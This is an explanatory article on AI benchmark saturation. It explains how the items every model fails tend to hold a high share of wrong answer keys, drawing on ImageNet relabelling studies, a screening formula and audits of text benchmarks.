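# Shared failures on AI benchmarks: telling wrong answer keys from questions that are really hard

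## What a stalled benchmark score can mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. In the simplest kind, each item is a question paired with a reference answer, called the answer key. A grader, which may be a few lines of code, another language model or a person, compares each response with the key and marks it right or wrong. The score is the share of items marked right.

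Benchmark scores tend to climb for months or years and then stop. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated, though their definitions differ somewhat. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, defines a benchmark as saturated once differences in score no longer separate models of different ability. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also require the top models to be close to the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnation if the top models are merely level with one another.

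Neither definition requires a score of 100%. Often a few per cent of the items are still marked wrong for every leading model. A shared failure is an item that the grader marks wrong for every model in a stated set (the panel), in every attempt counted. The models may be unable to answer it, or the item may be faulty.

Arguing over the last few per cent may look pedantic, but forecasters depend on them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, because individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to show long trends. They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

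score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When the curve is used to infer capability from a score, one percentage point represents a much larger difference in capability near the top of the scale than in the middle. Going from 50% to 51% takes a rise of 0.04 in α(C − D), while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70, about eighteen times as much. A few wrong keys therefore distort capability estimates most near the top, where the leading models score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, but the curve in their basic model still runs to 100%.

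*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses curves of this shape in its forecasts, including those for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Developers and governments use evaluations in fields like cybersecurity to decide which systems need stronger safeguards. If a score stalls because of wrong answer keys and they attribute the stall to the models' limits, they will underestimate the models.

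### Causes of a shared failure

The questions in this table are invented. Each one ends with every model in the panel marked wrong.

| Cause | Question | Answer key | What the models give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key error | How many edges does a regular dodecahedron have? | 20 | 30, which is right (20 is the number of corners) |
| Ambiguous question | What is the largest city in Georgia? | Atlanta | Tbilisi, the largest city in the country of that name |
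| Missing assumption | A drawer holds ten black and ten white socks. You take out two at random. How likely is it that both are black? | 1/4 | 9/38, because the question never mentions putting the first sock back |
| Grader error | What is the sine of 45 degrees? | √2/2 | 1/√2, the same number, which a comparison of strings rejects |
| Refusal | Which enzyme do nerve agents block? | Acetylcholinesterase | A polite refusal |
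| Cut-off output or missing tools | What is the sum of the first 5,000 prime numbers? | The correct sum | A long list of primes that breaks off at the length limit |
| Lack of ability | The photograph shows five tangled cables. Which plug belongs to the lamp? | C, as anyone can check with a finger | B from some models, E from others |

Only the cable question shows something the models cannot do. The dodecahedron, Georgia and sock questions are flawed items, which include questions with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or missing assumptions. The sine question and its key are sound, but the responses were graded incorrectly. A model error is a wrong response to a sound item that was graded correctly.

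Refusals and cut-off answers are hard to classify because the item is sound and the grading is correct, but the failure is weak evidence about ability. A model with a tool for running code, for example, could compute the sum of primes in a few lines. Whether a refusal should count against a model depends on the purpose of the score. A refusal matters to someone choosing a chatbot because the user doesn't get an answer. Someone estimating dangerous capabilities needs to know whether the model has the knowledge it withheld, since another user may find a way around the refusal.

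A question can also have a wrong key and be too hard, so that correcting the key still leaves every model wrong. Whether a failure counts as a missing assumption or a model error depends partly on convention. If every textbook in a field takes a condition for granted, an expert may fairly expect a model to supply it. The sock question doesn't meet that standard, because most readers would assume the first sock isn't put back.

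### Two benchmarks at 92%

Suppose the best models have stalled at 92% on two benchmarks of 1,000 items each, and within each benchmark they are all marked wrong on the same 80 items. In benchmark A, those 80 items have wrong answer keys, and the models answered all 1,000 questions correctly. In benchmark B, all the keys are right, and the 80 questions are too hard for the models.

A and B would look the same on a leaderboard. Their scores plateau at the same level, and even the marks on each question can be identical. Averaging over more attempts doesn't help, since a model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key will be marked wrong every time. The two benchmarks differ in their ceiling, the highest score a fully capable model could get with the current answer key, which is 92% for A and 100% for B. A forecaster should expect no further legitimate gains on A, while on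 B a better model could add eight points next month. Real benchmarks presumably mix the two cases in unknown proportion, and the plateau on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is ambiguous in the same way.

Researchers often assume that the questions models get wrong are hard, rather than checking for wrong answer keys. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* splits existing benchmarks into items that the three strongest earlier models all answer correctly and the rest, which serve as a harder set for measuring newer models. This design is reasonable for testing whether the full text of correct solutions predicts performance on harder items. But an item with a wrong key also lands in the harder set, unless all three models gave the same wrong answer as the key, and is then counted as a difficult question.

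### The origin of the problem in image recognition

Researchers first worked on both halves of the problem in image recognition, where an item is a photograph and its key is a label such as "tiger". Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used classifiers to find suspect labels. Their method, confident learning, uses the probabilities that a classifier gives each class on examples it was not trained on to estimate how many labels in the set are wrong. It then flags that many examples, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeds that of the given one. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random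 sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

On average, 51% of the flagged labels failed this check. That amounted to at least 3.3% of all labels on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. In the validation set of ImageNet, which holds 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers rejected 2,916 labels, or 6%. They agreed on one better label for 1,428 of these, so only about half of the rejected labels were clear errors in the answer key, even though naming a photograph is a simple task. In 597 of the other photographs they saw both the labelled object and the classifier's suggestion, in 293 they saw neither, and in the remaining 598 they reached no majority.

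The 6% is also a lower bound. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review a sample of ImageNet photographs, including some that the algorithm had not flagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with the crowd workers' five, and found that 16% of the unflagged ones were also mislabelled. That puts the true figure nearer 20%.

On the ImageNet photographs whose labels had an agreed correction, the network that ranked first of 34 by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, apparently because it had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes. A wrong key therefore doesn't always produce a shared failure, and a model could score above 92% on benchmark A, though that wouldn't be a good sign.

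In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 networks that differed in architecture, learning rate, random starting point and other settings. All 13 misclassified the same 14.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is over 7,000 images. The networks were right about 69% of the time, so if their errors had been independent and the images equally hard, the expected number of images that all 13 got wrong would have been roughly 0.01 (0.31¹³ × 50,000). Among 11 much more varied models, 11.5% of the images were "impossible" (at least 10 models got them wrong) and 46.0% were "trivial" (at least 10 got them right).

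Meding and colleagues attribute the impossible images mainly to the pictures themselves, and only in small part to label errors. Models averaged 61% on images that human observers found normally presented and 34% on images that observers found very odd. Models also did badly on images without a clear main subject.

That last conclusion now looks doubtful. They counted label errors with the confident-learning software, which misses a great many, as the expert review showed. Their own follow-up experiment also gives reason for doubt. They drew 100 images each from the trivial, impossible and in-between groups, removed those with known label errors, and evened the groups out at 57, so at least one group seems to have lost around 43 images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which uses a complete human relabelling, finds wrong labels on 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all get wrong, compared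 with 11.1% of all images, a rise known as enrichment. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Guo's panel is larger and leaves only 3.8% of the images as shared failures, but 61% is too large a share to call minor.

### How common saturation is now

The broadest recent count of saturated benchmarks comes from Akhtar and colleagues, who studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each benchmark, they checked whether the gap between the best and fifth-best scores was larger than chance would produce. They divided the gap by its standard error to get a ratio R, and defined a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the scores can't distinguish the top models, and it falls toward 0 as R grows. It was at least 0.7 (high or very high saturation) for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 (very high) for 14 of those.

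Even among benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support a firm conclusion.

"Nearly half" is a rough figure, because the index depends on a choice about sample size. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 items. Using the square root gives an index of 0.78, which is high saturation, while using the full 10,000 gives practically zero. In their sensitivity test, switching to the full number left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks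 stayed in the same category.

A more important limit for studying shared failures is that the index uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so Benchmarks A and B would get the same value. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that faults in a benchmark can cause a plateau. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, where OpenAI reported that many of the frequently failed tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. They also note documented quality problems, including wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were saturated more often, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the comparison can't show that the faults caused the plateaus.

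*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how fewer of a benchmark's items distinguish between models as it ages. Near the end of its useful life, most items are ones that every strong model passes, along with a small group that every strong model fails. The items in this small group need to be checked to see whether their answer keys are wrong or the questions are really hard.

### The order of the diagnosis

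The first step is to name the panel of models, set the number of attempts, and list the items that no model got right. Checking for refusals, cut-off answers and missing tools at this stage is useful because a rerun under better conditions may take the affected items off the list without an expert's help.

The next step is to read the models' answers. If the models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is suspect. If their answers vary widely, the question may just be hard. Neither pattern is proof, since models can share a mistake. Response statistics from both weaker and stronger models then help rank the questions by how likely their keys are to be wrong. Both steps take little work compared with the last one, which is to have people who know the subject work through the questions, ideally without seeing the key first.

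The reviewers then have to decide whether each failure comes from a wrong key, an unclear question, bad grading or a real limit of the model, or mark it undecided. It makes sense to recompute the score only after they have done this. If they find that 50 of the 80 shared failures come from flawed items and drop those items, a model that scored 920 out of 1,000 now has 920 out of 950, or 96.8%, and the remaining 30 items may be ones it really cannot answer.

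## Why questions that every model fails include many wrong answer keys

In the example above, 50 of the 80 shared failures came from flawed items, although those 50 items made up only 5% of the benchmark. A gap like that is normal because a hard question stops being a shared failure as soon as one model in the panel solves it, while a question with a wrong key remains one until a model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Wrong keys are therefore more common among shared failures than in the whole benchmark, and their share of the failures usually grows as the models get better.

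### The formula

A failure screen is any rule that keeps the items a chosen set of models gets wrong. The items it keeps are the survivors. Guo links the quality of the survivors to the quality of the whole benchmark:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of all items that have a wrong key, c is the share of wrongly keyed items that survive, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that have a wrong key. In a benchmark of N items, πN have wrong keys, and cπN of those survive. Since fN items survive in total, the share of survivors with wrong keys is θ = cπN/(fN) = cπ/f.

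This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any screen whatever. What makes θ rise is that f has two parts:

f = πc + (1 − π)h

where h is the share of correctly keyed items that survive. Better models push h toward zero, because they solve questions that earlier models missed. They usually have less effect on c, since a model that works out the right answer still fails an item with a wrong key. Whenever h falls by a larger factor than c, θ goes up.

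Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong answer keys, and every model fails 27 of those 30 questions, whichever panel of models is tested. If all the models in a weak panel also fail 291 of the 970 sound questions, wrong keys account for 27 of the 318 questions that every model fails, or 8%. If a better panel fails only 97 sound questions, the share is 27 of 124, or 22%. If a panel fails only 10, the share is 27 of 37, or 73%. The share rises even though the number of wrong keys stays at 30.

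### Guo's measurements on ImageNet

Measuring c requires finding the wrong labels among the items that models supposedly got right, as well as among the failures. ImageNet's validation set is one of the few where this is possible, because two separate projects have had people relabel its 50,000 photographs. In the newer one, ReImageNet, annotators started from scratch and drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects, or if the photograph shows no ImageNet class at all. Excluding the photographs with an unsure annotation, about 2% of the total, leaves 48,912, of which 5,410 (11.1%) have a wrong label.

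Guo then ran 103 public classifiers on the photographs. Most of the analysis uses 66 networks trained on ImageNet's own labels, ranging in accuracy from AlexNet (56.5%) to a BEiTv2 model (88.4%). All 66 got the same 1,892 photographs wrong. Of these, 1,833 have a clear annotation, and the 61% mentioned earlier is the share of those 1,833 with wrong labels. In the table below, the first three columns are Guo's figures, some rounded, and the last two are calculated from the formula.

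| Who must fail | Photographs that survive (f) | Survivors with a wrong label (θ) | Wrongly labelled photographs that survive (c) | Correctly labelled photographs that survive (h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 18% | 71% | 40% |
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 28% | 59% | 19% |
| The most accurate of the 66 | 11.6% | 42% | 44% | 8% |
| At least 50 of the 66 | 11.5% | 42% | 44% | 7% |
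| All 66 | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

Going from AlexNet to the most accurate network cuts h, the failure rate on correctly labelled photographs, by a factor of five, but it cuts c, the failure rate on wrongly labelled ones, by a factor of less than two. Both rates fall further when all 66 networks must fail, and h again falls faster. All 66 networks are about 13 times as likely to fail on a wrongly labelled photograph as on a correctly labelled one.

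The remaining 39% of the shared failures aren't all hard photographs either. In 26% of the shared failures, the label is correct but the photograph shows several labelled objects, so a network can name something that is there and still be marked wrong. Only 11% are the hard images someone would be looking for, correctly labelled photographs of a single object that none of the 66 networks could name. Retesting doesn't filter out the others. On eight fresh random crops of the shared failures, the networks gave the original label 0.7% of the time.

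The 61% figure is only as reliable as the relabelling behind it. ReaL, an older relabelling project, asked raters to accept or reject classes that models had proposed. By its labels, 15.7% of the original labels are wrong overall, compared with 69% of those on the shared failures. Both projects therefore find wrong labels concentrated among the shared failures, but they often disagree about individual photographs. Of the 9,858 photographs that at least one project counts as mislabelled, only 3,008 are counted by both. "Wrong label" here means wrong by one reasonable standard, and some of the photographs are close calls.

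### Most wrong labels are somewhere else

Solving the formula for c gives the share of all wrong labels that the screen has caught:

c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

About 1,120 of the 5,410 wrong labels are among the shared failures. The other 4,300 or so are on photographs where at least one of the 66 networks gave the same wrong label and was marked correct. Correcting the labels on only the shared failures would therefore remove about a fifth of the errors.

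Many wrong labels escape the list partly because a photograph is removed if even one of the 66 networks matches its label. A wrong label is also often a near miss, such as a similar breed of dog, which a weak network may well pick by mistake. Some networks have also learned the labellers' mistakes, larger ones more than smaller ones according to Northcutt and colleagues. Learned mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because Guo saw much the same enrichment with models that had never been trained on ImageNet's labels.

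A strict screen is in effect a label-error detector, except that people keep the items it flags instead of discarding them. Guo tested this by ranking the photographs by the average probability that the 66 networks gave to the original label, a simple method related to confident learning. Guo then took the lowest-ranked photographs, as many as the strict screen had kept. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the screen's, and the two sets shared 77% of their photographs.

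### The curve and its tests

The table has two rows with almost the same f, one for a single very accurate network and one for a vote of 66, and they also have almost the same θ. Guo found this pattern across 462 screens, which required more networks to fail, more crops per network, or both. The share that survives matters more than how the screen gets there. The points lie near a power law:

θ ≈ 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47)

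Each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels among them rises by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is 1.34 for adding networks to the screen and 1.49 for adding crops to one network. For the screen of all 66 networks, the formula gives 67%, a little above the measured 61%. The formula only summarises the data and fails at the ends of the range. Below about 1.6% survivors, it would give a share of wrong labels above 100%, so Guo caps it at 100%.

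Adding attempts by cropping the photograph works less well. ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark discussed below, gave its model 324 differently zoomed crops of each photograph. Guo tried these on photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. At least one crop produced the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled photographs, but also for 78% of the wrongly labelled ones, presumably because some crop happened to frame a similar object. With that many tries, models also happen to give wrong answers that match the key, and the factor per halving drops to 1.24.

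Guo chose the screens and the prediction rules before looking at any results from the models and data held back for testing. The first test used two other families of models: 22 that match images with text and have no ImageNet training, and 14 pretrained on far larger collections of images. The curve's predictions for their screens were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points in both families. Assuming no enrichment, or assuming that every wrong label survives, gave errors of at least 29 points. Assuming that a fixed share of the wrong labels survives each type of screen was a tougher comparison, with errors of 6 to 7 points. These are good results, but they all come from the same photographs. They show that the choice of models matters little on ImageNet, without testing whether the curve holds for other data.

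On other data the curve did worse, and at the strictest screens it mostly predicted too little enrichment. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. According to a human relabelling, 11.9% of its labels are wrong. Among the photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified, the curve predicted that 27% would have wrong labels, which matched the relabelling. But for the 726 photographs that all 66 networks got wrong, it predicted 46% and the relabelling gave 67%. These numbers imply c ≈ 0.41, twice the value for the original set, so "a fifth of the wrong labels" doesn't hold for every dataset. The size of the error also depends on who reviews the labels. When Guo used two AI judges in place of the human relabelling, the curve's predictions were slightly too high.

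CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, is closer to a saturated benchmark. Only 0.8% of its 10,000 test labels differ from what most people say they see, and the best classifier in the test also misclassified 0.8% of the pictures. The strictest screens left between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of these had wrong labels. In one case 7 of 13 labels were wrong, or 54%, compared with 0.8% in the whole set. The curve was off by 10 points on average here. Guo attributes the high share of wrong labels to the classifiers rarely missing a correctly labelled picture, which keeps h close to zero and leaves few such pictures in the screened set. Thirteen pictures are a small sample, and the 7 wrong labels are only about a tenth of the 80 or so in the whole set, so the screen missed most of them.

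Among these tests, VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, comes closest to having questions with written answers. Ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo calls that answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten gave it. The official answer is disputed for 19% of the 50,000 questions, but for 66% of those that all six vision-language models in the panel failed. The ImageNet curve predicted the results of the 27 screens to within 1.6 points on average. One of the questions that all six failed asks what a man is doing. The official answer is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave, while the models offered answers such as "examining specimen" and "looking". Requiring an exact match to one such answer is harsh. Under VQA's own rule, which accepts any answer that three people gave, the curve's average error grew to 7.9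 points. A disputed answer may also still be correct, so this test measures ambiguity more than errors in the key.

### Benchmarks built from what models fail

When a benchmark saturates, some researchers deliberately screen for failures, making a harder benchmark from the examples that current models get wrong. ImageNet-D contains generated images that four models failed. ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP, an image-text model, could not classify correctly in any of 324 crops.

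Guo applied both rules to ImageNet's validation photographs, whose correct labels are known. The ImageNet-D rule kept 10.8% of the photographs, and 41.4% of those had wrong labels (the curve predicted 41.5%). The ImageNet-Hard rule kept 3.3%, of which 53.6% had wrong labels (predicted 47.3%). This test leaves out the cleaning that builders do afterwards, so the released benchmarks may have fewer wrong labels. Guo could check this for ImageNet-Hard because half of its images come from ImageNet. Of the 5,464 images that Guo could match to a clear annotation, 32% show none of the objects that the benchmark accepts as an answer. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated the remaining noise at 14.7%, but they did not describe the manual inspection behind that estimate.

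The curve greatly overestimated the share of wrong labels in Guo's replay of a third benchmark, ImageNet-A. That benchmark contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified when choosing among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the replay, 2.3% of the photographs passed this screen, and 24% of those had wrong labels, compared with the 60% that the curve predicted for so strict a screen. The screen still concentrated errors, since 24% is nearly four times the 6.5% rate among all photographs of those 200 classes.

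The short list of answers explains the difference. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the same rule kept 6.9% of the photographs, and 28% of those had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction. Cutting the list to 200 removes every confusion with the other 800 classes, and these confusions seem to be about as common on correctly labelled photographs as on wrongly labelled ones. In the formula, f falls to a third, c falls by slightly more, and θ hardly changes. A screen that keeps fewer photographs therefore doesn't necessarily keep a higher share of wrong labels.

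The released ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of wrong labels. After screening for images that models got wrong, its builders had people pick out clear photographs of a single object. One annotator, who saw no model outputs, judged 200 of the images for Guo and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that could be decided, compared with 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. This evidence is thin, since the rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the 60 unclear images.

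AdVQA is a similar case. People wrote its questions to fool a model, and Guo expected more disputed answers than in VQA v2 but found fewer (10.5% against 19.2%). AdVQA's builders had asked other annotators whether each question could be answered from the picture, and kept it only if at least two said yes. Guo suggested this filtering as the explanation only after seeing the result, but it fits ImageNet-A too. However, ImageNet-Hard's builders also cleaned their set, and a third of its ImageNet images still have wrong labels, so it seems to matter how thoroughly people check the items that models fail.

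### How much of this carries over to text

The percentages above should not be applied directly to language benchmarks. Guo's paper is a single-author preprint about images, and AI coding agents ran its experiments under Guo's direction. The code and data were not yet public when the preprint appeared in November 2026, so outsiders could not rerun the analysis. The paper mentions a companion manuscript on the answer keys of text benchmarks, which was still in preparation and had apparently not come out by early December.

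The formula carries over, but c and h may be quite different. If the answer to a question is a long number, a model will almost never match a wrong key by accident, so c should be close to 1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that doesn't know the answer picks the wrong key about a quarter of the time, so at least one model in a large panel probably will, which lowers c. A leaked answer key would also lower c, because a model that has memorised the wrong answer is marked correct. Enrichment should therefore be stronger on questions with open answers than on multiple choice, though these are deductions from the formula, not measurements.

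The earliest evidence from language predates today's chatbots. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four datasets with AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of the examples, deletes the examples that most classifiers get right, and repeats. They ran it with 18 language models. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each example has labels from five crowd workers.

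The five workers agreed less on the examples that survived filtering when the filter used a stronger model. They agreed strongly on the examples removed in the first round, whichever model the filter used. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. Guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also became unstable. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, because any of these could explain the low agreement.

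Their result differs from Guo's in one way. On MNLI and SNLI, agreement fell steadily as the filtering model got stronger, but the number of survivors did not. So the share that survives can't be the only thing that matters, at least for this kind of filter. If low agreement partly reflects wrong labels, stronger models left a set of about the same size but with more wrong labels.

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known current text benchmark built this way. Experts wrote its questions, and the builders accepted only those that the leading models of the time failed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) excluded 86 of its 202 text-only physics questions, or 43%, as benchmark errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a lower rate, with 16 unphysical or incorrect reference answers among 99 physics questions, but it looked only at questions with a single exact answer.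 Some other questions turned out to be ill-posed or to have several defensible answers. The answer to one of these depends on whether an engineer sets the limit in a fatigue calculation at one million or ten million load cycles, which are equally standard choices. Both error rates are high, but neither paper had the error rate among all the questions experts submitted, including those the models solved, which is needed to tell how much the screening added.

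Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) compared the questions models answered worst and best in *BioEVAL*, a set of bioengineering questions from 22 research groups. After testing models on 380 multiple-choice questions, they mixed the 20 worst-answered with the 20 best-answered and gave them to experts from other groups, who did not know which were which. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the worst-answered questions and 5 of the best-answered ones. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But not all of the worst-answered questions were shared failures, and experts may request revisions for many reasons other than a wrong key, as the 5 complaints about easy questions suggest. Comparing the two extremes also makes the contrast look larger than a comparison with average questions would.

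Wrong keys can be concentrated among the questions that every model fails only if the test contains some. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and checked by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. A high-school exam with 25 such questions had two wrong keys, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. Two other exams, with 48 multiple-choice questions between them, had no wrong keys among the questions checked. The remaining failures were questions that were hard, needed a picture, or referred to an earlier question the model had not seen.

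Screens of text benchmarks also seem to miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used the probabilities that models gave to the options to look for suspicious questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its signals did much better than random checking, but each found only two to four of the nine questions that experts had marked as flawed. The comparison with the ImageNet result is loose, because nine questions is a very small sample and these signals don't select questions by whether models fail them.

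Even without a relabelling, the formula limits θ to at most π/f, because c cannot exceed 1. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to twelve models, and all twelve missed 107 of them, or 3.5%. That is close to the 3.8% of photographs that survived Guo's strictest screen, but the share of wrong keys could still differ. For about 61% of the 107 keys to be wrong, as with Guo's photographs, at least 65 of the 3,076 keys, or 2.1%, would have to be wrong. If the true rate is 1%, wrong keys can explain at most 31 of the 107 failures, and the other 76 need a different explanation.

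## Deciding which questions count as failed by every model

All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models missed the same 107 medical questions, but the list would have been different with other models or more attempts. Anyone compiling such a list has to choose the models, the number of attempts, the tools and the settings, and each choice affects which questions end up on it.

Published lists of questions that every model failed vary widely. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from five developers on 23,250 questions about images, allowing each model eight attempts per question. They found 695 questions (3%) that no model solved. After a manual check, they attributed 27.8% of these failures to defects, which included flawed items and answers that the grading program couldn't match reliably.

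*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* built its lists with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had up to five attempts per question on two benchmarks and one attempt on two others. That was enough for the audit's purpose of finding out why graders were rejecting answers, but one miss by one model is weak evidence that a question is too hard for current models.

### How many attempts

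Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a question on one attempt and miss it on the next. If it solves a question with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a question 5% of the time fails four attempts in a row 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If five such models get four attempts each, all 20 attempts fail 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In a benchmark with 100 questions like this, about 36 would count as shared failures, although every model can sometimes solve them.

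The same formula gives an upper bound on the solve rate after a run of failures. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Attempts without a success (n) | 95% upper bound on the solve rate | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 96 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
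| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Four attempts therefore rule out very little. Ruling out a solve rate of 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Yuan and colleagues' protocol has 96 attempts, eight from each of twelve models.

When the attempts come from several models, the bound applies to the panel's average solve rate. Twenty failures, four from each of five models, put the average below 14%, but the best model has failed only four times and might still solve the item half the time. An evaluator who wants to measure the best model's ability should give that model most of the extra attempts. The attempts also have to be random enough to count separately, since a model set to always pick the likeliest word gives nearly the same response each time.

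Evaluators summarise repeated attempts with mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, or pass@k, the share of questions solved at least once in k attempts. Only pass@k matters for a list of shared failures, because one success removes a question from the list. On the 116 questions that the physics audit kept from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean@4 of 78.7% and a pass@4 of 91.4%. So 21% of its attempts failed, but it failed all four attempts on only 10 questions. If the 116 questions had been equally hard, the expected number with four failures would have been less than one. Most of the 10 are therefore probably harder for the model than the average question, or still have something wrong with them.

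When collecting failures, the audit stopped at the first success. This saves money, but it doesn't show whether an item would be solved once in five attempts or every time, which is needed to tell a solution from a lucky guess.

### Which models, with which tools

Twenty attempts by one model can give a fair estimate of that model's solve rate, but they are weak evidence about other models' solve rates. Suppose 30% of developers have models that reliably solve a certain item, and the other developers' models never solve it. The chance that five models all fail is 70% if they come from one randomly chosen developer, but about 17% (0.7⁵) if they come from five different developers that work independently.

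*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, warns that models are not entirely independent of one another because they share training data and ancestry. Models can also share mistakes, so *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats seven runs that agree on an answer other than the key as a reason to review the item, not as proof of an error.

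Leaving out each developer's models in turn shows how much the results depend on any single developer. The position paper did this with 122 models from 17 developers on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. The estimates of question difficulty hardly changed, and their average correlation with the original estimates was 0.999. A list of shared failures is likely to be much less stable, because difficulty is an average over all the models, while a single success can take a question off the list. The same test is therefore worth running on the list. If leaving out one developer's models adds 40 questions to a list of 80, then either only that developer's models can solve those 40, or they have seen the answers.

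Tools and reasoning effort can change the list too. When the physics auditors collected failures from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools only on its fifth attempt, and 98 of the 202 questions remained unsolved. In a separate run of four attempts, all with tools, 89 remained unsolved. Chance may account for part of the difference. Still, anyone claiming that models cannot solve a question should test them with their best tools and highest reasoning effort. Yuan and colleagues used medium effort for the commercial models that offered a choice. That is sensible for comparing models at a reasonable cost, but more effort might have solved some of the 695.

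### Matches that are only guesses

The rule that one success removes an item works badly for multiple-choice questions. If every model guesses at random among four options, the chance that 20 guesses all miss the key is 0.3%. With ten options, it is still only 12%. A very hard question with a valid key will therefore almost always drop off the list, even though no model has solved it.

Guessing can also hide wrong keys. If a weak model guesses on each of four attempts at a four-option question, it has a 68% chance of matching a wrong key at least once. A single match removes the question from the list, even if the strong models give the right answer every time. Adding models to the panel can therefore make the list worse for multiple-choice questions.

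A better rule compares the number of matches with what guessing would produce. Twenty random guesses among four options give five matches on average, and nine or more only 4% of the time. An item with eight matches or fewer might stay on the list as "not shown to be solved". This threshold is rough, since models tend to favour the same tempting wrong options instead of guessing at random. An item should also come off the list if the strongest model matched the key on all four of its attempts, because four random guesses would all match only 0.4% of the time.

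Free-form answers are much less likely to match the key by chance, but a model may have memorised the answer. One problem in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement at a particular contest. Nobody could work that out without the contest papers, yet GPT-5 gave the key's answer, 22. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the benchmark may have leaked into training data.

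### Checking the grading first

Reviewing a question and its key takes an expert's time, which is wasted if the grader misread a correct answer. In the physics audit, 95 of 250 rejections were grader errors. The most detailed comparison of two graders comes from Ballon and colleagues, who released Omni-MATH-2, their revision of Omni-MATH, in January 2026.

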